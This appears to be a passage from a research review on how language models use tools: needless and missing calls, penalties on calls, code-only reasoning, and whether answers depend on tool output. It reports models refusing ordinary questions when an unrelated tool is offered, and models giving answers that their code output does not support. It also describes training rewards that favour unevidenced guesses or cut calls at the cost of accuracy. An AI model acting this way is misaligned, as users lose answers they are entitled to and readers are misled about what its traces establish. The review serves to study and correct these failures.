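The researchers tried to reduce the calls by changing the prompt. Telling the models to use tools only if necessary had almost no effect. Telling them that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly reduced calls on easy and hard tasks alike. Averaged over six models, it removed 0.55 calls per easy task and 0.35 per hard task, while accuracy fell by 6.3 points on easy tasks and 11.1 on hard ones. The loss of accuracy per call removed was therefore nearly three times as large on hard tasks. The effect varied by model. Qwen3-14B made fewer than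 half as many calls, and its overall accuracy dropped from 93.7% to 77.3%, whereas Llama-3.3-70B made 22% fewer calls and gained a point.

Requiring the models to reason about whether they needed a tool helped some Qwen models on easy tasks, but it cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 79.5% to 31.2%. Accuracy fell because the Llama model described the tool calls it was going to make but never wrote a valid one.

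### A signal in the activations

A model's activations differ between tasks it can solve without tools and tasks it can't, even before it writes its first word. Sun and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt and trained a simple classifier on 900 tasks to predict whether the model would fail without tools. They then tested the classifier on pairs of new tasks, one that the model failed without tools and one that it solved. The classifier gave the failed task the higher score in 89% to 96% of pairs, depending on the model. It did nearly as well within each difficulty level, so it wasn't merely separating easy tasks from hard ones.

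Sun and colleagues' title claims that models "already know" when to call tools, which goes further than this evidence. Long numbers and unfamiliar names are visible in the question, and a classifier could use them even if the model never assessed its own ability. They acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out. On six ordinary question-answering sets, where the wording offers fewer such clues, the same classifier ranked only 67% to 80% of pairs correctly.

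The signal is useful in either case. In Probe&Prefill, the harness runs the classifier and writes the first sentence of the model's response. Depending on the classifier's prediction, it writes that the model will answer directly or that it will call a tool. The model continues from there and can still do the opposite. The table compares this method with the ordinary prompt on all 2,250 tasks. The figures for solving easy tasks alone also include some three-step tasks.

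| Model | Easy tasks solved without tools (%) | Accuracy, ordinary prompt (%) | Calls | Accuracy, Probe&Prefill (%) | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.0 | 88.2 | 2,709 | 88.3 | 2,128 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4 | 89.2 | 2,118 | 88.5 | 1,309 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.9 | 93.7 | 2,211 | 92.4 | 1,227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8 | 94.1 | 2,404 | 90.1 | 1,155 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8 | 79.5 | 3,708 | 69.7 | 2,381 |
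| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.7 | 83.1 | 4,377 | 88.3 | 2,871 |

On average, the method removed 38% of the calls and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. This includes a loss of almost 10 points for one Llama model and a gain of 5 for the other, and both often did not follow the inserted sentence. A developer can also set the classifier's threshold according to what a call costs. At a more cautious setting, Qwen3-14B made a third fewer calls than with the ordinary prompt and scored slightly higher, at 94.1%.

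Ordinary fine-tuning was less reliable. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 6,000 examples, with direct answers for tasks it could solve alone and tool calls for the rest. Its calls rose slightly, from 0.94 to 1.00 per task. Qian and colleagues had more success training on solutions that gave a reason at each step for using a tool or not. Llama 3.1 8B then made 0.76 calls per GSM8K problem instead of 2.53, and its accuracy held steady at about 83%. On problems adapted from MATH, however, its overuse rate barely fell, from 35.6% to 35.2%.

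### The opposite error

Models also fail to call tools they need. Cheng and colleagues measured both errors in four small models. The models had a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 factual questions of TruthfulQA. Each figure is a share of all questions in the set.

| Model | Arithmetic, needless call (%) | Arithmetic, missing call (%) | TruthfulQA, needless call (%) | TruthfulQA, missing call (%) |
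|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2 | 3.5 | 13.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0 | 14.5 | 23.1 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4 | 30.1 | 14.9 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0 | 39.0 | 12.7 | 20.1 |

Missing calls outnumber needless ones in six of the eight comparisons. Qwen3-8B overuses the calculator but underuses search. But the strict threshold inflates the number of missing calls, because a model that gets a question right 95% of the time still has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts, and answering such a question directly is often sensible.

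Cheng and colleagues also trained two classifiers on the activations, one to predict whether the model needs a tool and the other whether it will call one. At the last point before the model starts writing, the two classifiers rely on almost unrelated features of the activations. The researchers call this a knowing-doing gap, because information about the need is present but has little influence on the choice. They then used the first classifier to force or block calls. For Qwen3-8B, the two errors together fell from 41.6% to 9.4% of arithmetic problems and from 30.5% to 19.9% of TruthfulQA questions. They didn't report whether the answers became more accurate. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, 2026) reports better task performance for most open models with a similar method.

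Larger models also underuse tools. In one of Qian and colleagues' tests, users made requests that left out two to four details, and the tool let the model ask the user questions. GPT-4o asked an average of 1.17 questions per request.

### Two causes of overuse

Zeng and colleagues, writing in April 2026, attribute overuse to a misjudgment by the model and a flaw in its training.

The models misjudge what they can solve on their own. Each model first attempted mathematics problems 1,024 times without tools, then received a Python interpreter, and its calls were counted. A model that judged its own ability well would make fewer calls on problems it nearly always solves. But the number of calls hardly depended on how often the model had solved the problem alone. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it had solved more than 90% of the time and often made none on problems it had solved less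 than 20% of the time. The exact average is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives Qwen3-8B only 0.56 calls per simple GSM8K problem.

Training is flawed because the outcome reward doesn't penalize calls. The right side of the decision rule is therefore zero, and even a tiny gain in accuracy justifies another call. Zeng and colleagues repeated ReTool's training with Qwen2.5-7B and saw the model's calls rise from 2.2 to 6.8 per AIME problem. An interpreter is very useful on these problems, so some of the additional calls must have helped, but the total exceeded the researchers' estimate of the most calls a correct solution needs.

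When none of the available tools was relevant to the question, leading commercial models still called a tool in 19.8% of cases, and open models in 37.5%.

Zeng and colleagues also report that access to tools lowered accuracy on simple GSM8K problems by an average of 3.3 to 14.5 points, depending on the group of models, though one model, SimpleTIR-7B, gained 7 points. Part of the average drop is an artifact of how they chose the problems. They picked problems on which the model scored high without tools, and scores selected for being high tend to fall when the test is repeated, with or without tools.

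They tested a remedy for each cause. For the misjudgment, they used direct preference optimization to train the model to favor correct attempts with few tool calls over attempts with many. The 32-billion-parameter ReTool model then made 82.8% fewer calls, and its accuracy rose by about 3 points. Qwen3-8B made 22.7% fewer calls, and its score rose on GSM8K and AIME 2025 but fell from 43.3% to 33.3% on AIME 2024, a difference of three questions. For the flaw in training, they changed the reward.

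### Rewards that penalize calls

In the new reward, a wrong answer still earns −1, but a correct one earns 1 minus 0.05 for each call. If the model is right with probability p₀ without a call and p₁ with one, its expected reward is 2p₀ − 1 without the call and 1.95p₁ − 1 with it. The call pays off if

p₁ > 1.026 · p₀.

A model that is right 95% of the time without a tool should call one only if that raises its accuracy above 97.4%, while a model that is right 10% of the time should call one for any noticeable improvement. With this reward, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1.7 calls instead of 5.1 over three test sets and lost 1.1 points of accuracy. The 32-billion-parameter model made 60.7% fewer calls and gained 0.9 points.

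*OTC* (2025) uses a reward that combines correctness with the number of tool calls. It cut calls by up to 73.1% on question-answering sets while accuracy stayed comparable. According to *CARE-PO* (2026), the method judges each attempt against the correct attempt with the fewest calls in its group. This is a risk for questions that need evidence. If three attempts each search twice and find the right answer, while a fourth guesses it without searching, the guess becomes the standard, and training favors it over the attempts that have evidence in their traces.

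Efficiency measures can hide such a loss. *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, a later version of the work, uses tool productivity, which is the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with 100 calls has a productivity of 0.8. If it learns to make only 25 calls and answers 50 questions correctly, its productivity rises to 2.0, although it answers 30 fewer questions correctly than before.

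Whether penalties lead to underuse seems to depend on the task and the penalty's strength. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training can stop a model from trying tools and so from learning when they help. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports a 14.2% drop in exact-match accuracy for OTC with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method, which accounts for problem difficulty, made 44.4% fewer calls than its baseline on AIME 2024 and scored 6.6 points higher. In *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains a model to check scientific claims against charts and other material, adding an OTC-style term reduced calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per example and raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points on two test sets.

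Another approach penalizes only needless calls. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a small language model judges each call, and the reward falls only if a "competent model" wouldn't have needed that call. This standard is the same whichever model is being trained, so the judge would presumably mark many of Qwen3-1.7B's calls on easy tasks as needless, even though that model fails most of those tasks without tools.

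### A tool that does harm without a call

The drawbacks described so far come from calling a tool, but merely offering one can also change a model's answers. The Qwen3 model that lost eight points on competition problems, for example, hardly ever used its interpreter. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in September with ordinary factual questions.

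One study used 500 pairs of questions in ten fields, with one tool per field. One question in each pair calls for the tool, such as a request for the current weather in Paris. The other is on a related subject but outside the tool's function, such as which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. Six models answered the second question with and without access to the tool, and were not told to use or avoid it. They answered 98.2% of these questions correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it.

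| Model | Correct, no tool (%) | Correct, unneeded tool on offer (%) | Called the tool (%) | Correct with added instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 | 93.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 | 83.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 | 95.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 | 97.6 |

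Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 76 points while calling the tool in only 7.8% of trials. Without a tool, it correctly identified an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed. When offered a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It apparently treated the tool's function as the limit of what it was allowed to answer. It would have scored very well on a test that measured only needless tool calls. For Llama, which called the tool in most trials, needless calls probably explain more of the loss. Grok and GPT-OSS-20B were almost unaffected, so offering tools doesn't necessarily cause the problem.

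For a model like Flash-Lite, a developer may be better off without the tool. Flash-Lite answered 78.8% of the questions that call for the tool correctly when it had it. If we assume that it could answer none of them without it, and a share s of users' questions call for the tool, then offering it raises overall accuracy only if

78.8s + 23.4(1 − s) > 99.4(1 − s),

which requires s to be above 0.49. In some fields, such as unit conversion, the model could surely answer some of these questions alone, which would push the break-even share even higher.

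Paturi and colleagues then added an instruction to the prompt telling the model that tools are optional and don't limit which questions it may answer, and that it should answer directly if the tool doesn't fit. This raised the average over the six models from 63.5% to 88.0%, but some models did worse on the questions that do call for a tool. GPT-OSS-20B used the tool on 72.4% of them instead of 94.4%, and its accuracy there fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 86.8%, although it used the tool about as often as before. Flash-Lite and Llama improved on the same questions, so the instruction is worth testing separately for each model. Each question ran only once per condition, which matters little for a drop of 76 points but makes the smaller differences uncertain.

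### Extra calls as checks

The overuse rate counts every call on a question the model can answer alone as waste, but a model can rarely predict which of its answers will be wrong. Suppose it gets 95 of 100 questions right alone and 99 with a calculator. If it uses the calculator on every question, its overuse rate is 95%, yet the calls eliminate four of its five errors. If each call costs 2 cents and each correct answer is worth $1, the 100 calls cost $2 and the four additional correct answers are worth $4.

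A tool call is easier to justify when a correct answer is worth more. If the answer is worth $1,000, a 2-cent call pays for itself when it raises the chance of being right by more than 0.00002, which could justify a calculator even for simple sums. Even after Qian and colleagues' training, models sometimes ran code for calculations such as 30 × 40 / 2, giving accuracy as the reason. The researchers list this among the errors but note that people use calculators in the same way. A call also leaves a result in the trace that a reader can verify, unlike arithmetic the model does internally.

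An extra tool call is useful as a check only if it could reveal a mistake, and a program that repeats the model's misreading of a problem won't reveal that misreading. Counting cases by brute force after deriving a formula is a better test, because the two methods are unlikely to fail in the same way. The model must also respond when the results disagree. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with corrupted tool outputs, models often had the correct number in their reasoning but still gave the user the tool's false one.

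## Code in the trace that does not support the answer

A trace may not justify its answer even if every call ran and every output is genuine. A reader has to check whether the code ran, whether the answer depends on its output, and whether that output establishes the claim.

The harness's log shows whether the code ran, but not whether the run contributed to the answer. Guo and colleagues describe a model that was asked what a glove in a photo of street food was made of. Before answering, it ran a program that displayed the same photo unchanged, so the output gave it no new information.

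Output can also matter and still fall short. Suppose a user asks whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upward, and the model runs this program:

```python
from sympy import isprime
print(all(isprime(n*n + n + 41) for n in range(40)))
```

The interpreter prints "True", because the formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39. If the model therefore answers yes, its answer depends on the code's output but is wrong, because at n = 40 the formula gives 40 × 41 + 41 = 1681, which is 41². The output proves only the smaller claim that the first 40 values are prime.

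A program may also solve a different problem from the one the user asked, as with Pete's contact lenses. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that PAL was the least robust of the compared methods to variations of grade-school problems, and that further rounds of code didn't correct a wrong equation.

### THINC: reasoning in code

Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, blame part of the trouble on the usual format, in which text and code alternate. They make three criticisms of it:

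- **Code that only confirms.** The model works out the answer in text and then runs a program to check it, so the interpreter contributes no new step.
- **Text errors that enter the code.** If the model multiplies 17 by 23 in text, gets 381 instead of 391 and writes `total = 381` in its next program, the interpreter calculates correctly from a wrong number.
- **Duplicated work.** The text describes an algorithm step by step, and the code then repeats the description.

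The copied error is the most serious of these problems, because real tool output then appears to support a mistake that running the code could not have caught. Duplicated work mainly wastes tokens. Confirming code can be worth running if it could expose an error and the model would act on that error.

THINC, short for "thinking in code", removes the text between programs. The model writes one short plan and then only programs, each of which can build on earlier outputs. In the notation used for ToRA, a trace is r₁a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ followed by the answer, where r₁ is the plan and each aᵢ is a program with output oᵢ.

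To teach this format, Hwang and colleagues prompted Qwen3.5-27B with three worked examples and collected its solutions to competition problems. They kept a trace only if its answer was correct, it contained at least three programs, all of them ran without error, and the plan took up less than half of the tokens. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on the 12,200 remaining traces. They did not mask the interpreter's output at this stage because they had found that masking made no significant difference to performance. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning with GRPO and an outcome reward, allowing up to 20 calls per attempt at first and 40 later.

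The table gives accuracy over 16 attempts per problem, each limited to 32,000 tokens. The average also includes AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

| Model | Format | AIME 2026 (%) | HMMT 2025 (%) | BeyondAIME (%) | Average of five tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Text only | 76.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| The same, offered an interpreter | Text and code | 72.3 | 46.0 | 47.8 | 62.6 |
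| ReTool-32B | Text and code | 52.7 | 47.1 | 31.8 | 50.7 |
| ASTER-4B | Text and code | 78.8 | 73.1 | 54.0 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Text only | 82.1 | 68.8 | 54.1 | 75.2 |
| THINC-4B | Plan, then code | 86.0 | 74.0 | 56.1 | 78.1 |

The fairest comparison for THINC-4B is ASTER-4B, which started from the same model and had similar training. THINC-4B scores about four points higher on average and makes 6.1 calls per problem instead of 11.1. Most of the lead comes from AIME 2024 and AIME 2026, which have 30 questions each. On the other three tests the lead is between one and about two points, so the benefit of the format is less certain than it appears from the averages.

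Other results show that alternating text and code isn't a handicap in itself. The 4-billion-parameter TRICE model, which Cheng and colleagues trained in that format, scored about 11 points higher than THINC-4B on AIME 2025 and 15 points higher on BeyondAIME. The test conditions differed, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking without tools also scored higher in Cheng and colleagues' tests. But TRICE improved more over that starting model than THINC-4B did on both benchmarks.

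THINC-4B recovers well from crashes. When its first three programs failed, it still reached the right answer in more than 60% of attempts. After five failures, the figure was 33.3%, compared with 18.5% for ASTER-4B. But each model was tested on its own crashes, which may have occurred on problems of different difficulty.

### What "99.2% grounded" means

Hwang and colleagues report that 99.2% of THINC-4B's final answers are grounded, meaning that the answer appears in the output of at least one program in the trace. The figure is 88.4% for ReTool and 74.3% for rStar2-Agent, another model that alternates text and code. THINC-4B therefore almost never gives a number that appears only in its own text, which is a real improvement over the other two models.

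The measure can't show that the answer depends on the code's output. If a model derives 400 in text and then runs a program that prints 400, the answer counts as grounded, although Hwang and colleagues criticize this kind of confirming code. THINC's format makes such a derivation less likely, but the plan can still contain one.

An answer can also match the code's output by accident. Hwang and colleagues give a full trace for a problem that asks how many integers up to 100 equal a + b + ab for distinct positive integers a and b. The first program tries the possible pairs and prints 70, which is correct. The second prints 70 again and lists the 70 integers, which include 69 and 71. If the model had guessed 69 or 71, its answer would have counted as grounded too.

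The measure also does not show whether an answer is right. THINC-4B averages 78.1% accuracy, so at least a fifth of its attempts end in a wrong answer that one of its programs printed.

In the example, the output does establish the answer, because the program tries every pair with a and b up to 49, and a larger value of either would push a + b + ab above 100. The four later programs only confirm the result, so even this showcase trace contains a good deal of checking after the answer has been found.

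THINC's traces, too, still contain reasoning in words. The teacher was prompted to put its reasoning into comments, which Python ignores. One worked example in that prompt, about a grid of colored cells, includes a comment claiming that if no k neighboring cells in a row contain more than two colors, the colors must form contiguous blocks. A row that alternates between red and blue is a counterexample. The code beneath the comment still runs without error and prints a limit on the number of colors. The limit may be right, but the program only evaluates a formula that depends on the comment's claim.

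The prompt also told the teacher to copy earlier results into each new program, because variables did not carry over from one program to the next. The interpreter produces the intermediate values, but the model still has to copy them correctly.

### Changing a return and watching the answer

A direct way to test whether an answer depends on a tool's output is to change the output and see whether the answer changes. Yang and colleagues planted wrong numbers in an interpreter's output. Whenever one of these numbers reached a final answer, it showed that the answer depended on the output. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the output or may have read it carefully and rejected it.

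*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to six open models that examine images, most by cropping and enlarging a region. The harness replaced each crop with one of the same shape from a random place in the image. The table shows accuracy on V\*, a test of finding small details in large images.

| Model | No tool (%) | Real crops (%) | Random crops (%) | Reached the call limit with random crops (%) |
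|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 0 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 59.2 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 84.8 |

DeepEyes does equally well whatever the tool returns, so the crops barely affect its answers. Dependence on the crops seems to explain only part of the collapse of the last three models. These models often recognized that the crop was wrong and called the tool again until they had no calls left. When Wang and colleagues made them answer at the limit, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below the level with real crops.

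One experiment measured the effect of a single returned crop by keeping the trace fixed up to one call and replacing only the crop that call returned. The measure was the model's probability for the correct option minus its probability for the most likely wrong one. With DeepEyes, the real crop raised this gap by 0.412 on average and a random crop raised it by 0.359, so only 0.053 of the increase came from the crop's content and the rest came from making a call. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the increases were 0.200 and 0.001, so almost all of the increase came from the crop's content.

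Even Qwen3-VL-8B made many calls that could have little effect on its answer. In 70.7% of its traces, the answer was already almost certain before the first call, or no crop made a noticeable difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the outcome reward causes this, but they haven't tested it by training models with different rewards.

When Guo and colleagues blanked the tool's output but left the call in place, DeepEyesV2, a successor to DeepEyes that writes code, scored 83.8% on V\* instead of 82.2%. But its score on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, fell from 52.2% to 48.0%, so the model's dependence on tool output varies by task.

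A less demanding check is whether the tool's output is relevant at all. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to inspect the image crops behind correct answers on V\*. At least one crop showed the object in question for 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel Reasoner's. The paper adds a reward for each tool output that contains useful evidence. The judge sees the question and the output but not the model's reasoning, so the model can't earn the reward by describing a bad crop well. The paper reports many more relevant crops with no loss of accuracy, although the model could still fetch the right crop and answer without using it.

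Researchers can edit a model's own intermediate work in the same way. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had models trace a short Python function line by line in text and then state its output. Qwen3-235B's answer matched its own trace in 74% of cases. When the researchers changed one value in the trace, the answer matched the trace both before and after the edit in only 16% of cases. Some of this inconsistency is good judgment, since the model could still see the function and calculate the true output. But a person who corrects a step can't rely on the answer to change accordingly. Most of the inconsistency disappeared when a program computed the answer from the edited steps instead.

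### Correct returns that never reach the answer

Sometimes the code returns the correct result, but the model gives a different answer. In an example from *When to Trust Tools?*, the problem asks for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The program returned the correct value, 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached earlier in text.

The audit behind this example used a language model to check more than 32,000 traces for conflicts between reasoning and code output. Between 40% and 60% of the traces with wrong answers contained such a conflict, and in more than half of those, the model that wrote the trace followed its reasoning rather than the output. For each of the four models on each of the four test sets, at least 15% of the errors came from ignoring correct code output.

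The proposed remedy, Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration, needs no training. After each program, the harness calculates how confident the model was while writing it:

C = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n),

where pᵢ is the highest probability the model gave to any token at position i of the code. If C is at least 0.96, the harness inserts a sentence telling the model to believe the result. Otherwise it inserts one telling the model to improve the code or reconsider its reasoning. Suppose a program has 100 tokens. If 95 of them have a probability of 0.99 and five have 0.70, C is 0.973 and the model should trust the output. With ten tokens at 0.70, C is 0.956 and it should think again.

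This method raised average accuracy on five mathematics sets by 4.1 to 7.5 points across eight models. Setting the threshold very low or very high reduced accuracy, so the confidence score seems to be informative. But some of the starting scores look too low. ReTool's 32-billion-parameter model rose from 53.3% to 66.7% on AIME 2024, which is only about the same as the 67.0% that its developers reported. Hwang and colleagues measured 65.8% for the same model without such a method.

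The score also reflects the model's certainty about its code, not the accuracy of the interpreter's output. If that output were corrupted, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments, the harness would insert sentences supporting a false number when the model had written the program confidently. Because the inserted sentences are in the first person, a reader of the trace could mistake them for the model's own judgment.

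A model can fail to use a correct value even when it doesn't dispute it. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions that required a chemistry simulator. The simulator always gives the same output for the same input, so they could re-run all 11,007 of the agents' calls to determine whether an agent had computed the right value, whether it had seen it, and whether it had answered with it.

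In one case, the simulator's report gave a pH of 2.751, the correct option, but GPT-5.1 never opened the file where the harness had saved the report. GPT-5.1 instead read a second file that it had asked the simulator to create, which listed the pH as 2.75065. It truncated this value instead of rounding it and chose 2.750. When GPT-5.2 continued from identical simulations, it answered 71.2% of the questions correctly with the report in its context and 61.8% when it had to open the file.

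Telling the agents to round correctly didn't help, since their calculation was already sound. They improved when told that the report was authoritative, because they then knew which evidence to read. With this instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 answered correctly about 99% of the time once they had seen the right value.

### A computation in place of an argument

In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) studied correct answers that rely on a computation where the problem calls for an argument. They call this tool-induced myopia. An example is testing many cases and treating the result as a proof. The term doesn't cover using code for a long calculation within a complete derivation.

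One problem asks for every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash tried a few pairings by hand, then used a script to test all of them for each starting number up to some limit. The script found the sets that start at 1, 2 and 6. The model wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions", and its answer was correct.

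A short inequality would have turned the search into a proof. The smallest possible sum of two products is n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2), and the largest possible single product is (n + 4)(n + 5). The first minus the second equals (n − 6)(n + 3), which is positive whenever n is above 6. So only the starting numbers 1 to 6 can work, and a script can check all six.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues built a benchmark, PYMATH, from 1,679 competition problems for which GPT-5 judged Python helpful but not sufficient. On a small sample, two human annotators both agreed with 76.2% of these judgments. They tested seven models on 1,000 of the problems, with and without a code interpreter. They graded the reasoning separately from the answer, using only solutions with correct answers. GPT-5 compared the solutions produced with and without the interpreter and chose the one with fewer errors in logic, assumptions,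 strategy and algebra. It also counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing. A process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps, also graded each solution.

| Model | Correct, no tool (%) | Correct, with tool (%) | Steps missing, no tool (%) | Steps missing, with tool (%) | Solution with tool preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 45.7 | 49.9 | 41.4 |
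| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 48.1 | 49.9 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 45.5 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 38.8 | 43.8 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 54.2 | 56.6 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 40.2 | 40.9 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 50.9 | 52.8 | 58.6 |
| Average | 37.8 | 43.3 | 46.2 | 48.8 | 47.6 |

The table supports a weaker claim than Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning consistently deteriorates with the tool. The judge preferred the solutions without the tool for five models, but not for o4-mini or Claude Opus 4, whose accuracy improved most with the tool. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of the problems, more than any other model, and had the highest preference rate. The increase in missing steps is small, and solutions written without a tool also lack almost half of the reference steps, probably because many problems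 have more than one valid solution. The step scores fell from 76.7% to 71.1% on average, but the process reward model that assigns them rates GPT-4.1 mini far above GPT-5, which solves more than twice as many problems.

With the interpreter, algebra and arithmetic errors became rarer, while errors of logic, assumption and strategy became more common for nearly all models, which fits the diagnosis. Solutions with more interpreter calls also had weaker reasoning, but this may be because harder problems require more calls and leave more room for mistakes.

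The researchers then read the ten solutions from each model that looked worst on their measures, 70 in total, and found myopia in 54.3% of them. This shows that the measures can find real cases, but the percentage isn't an estimate of how common myopia is.

They tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. For the first, they added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to treat code results only as hints and derive the solution mathematically. The judge preferred the resulting solutions to those of the ordinary tool-using version in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%.

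The second is direct preference optimization on about 600 problems. The preferred solutions came from GPT-4.1 with the added sentence. The same model created the rejected solutions by rewriting part of each preferred one to rely on tool output and skip steps, while keeping the results the same. After training, the judge preferred the new version in 58.2% of comparisons, missing steps fell from 49.9% to 46.6%, and accuracy rose by 0.6 percentage points to 27.6%.

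By contrast, the score from the process reward model fell from 85.9% to 83.3%. The training also rewards derivations that appear in the text, and none of the four measures tests whether the answer depends on them. The model may have learned to derive the answer in the text, or to write a derivation while still taking the answer from the code's output. Changing that output and checking whether the answer changes would help distinguish the two possibilities.
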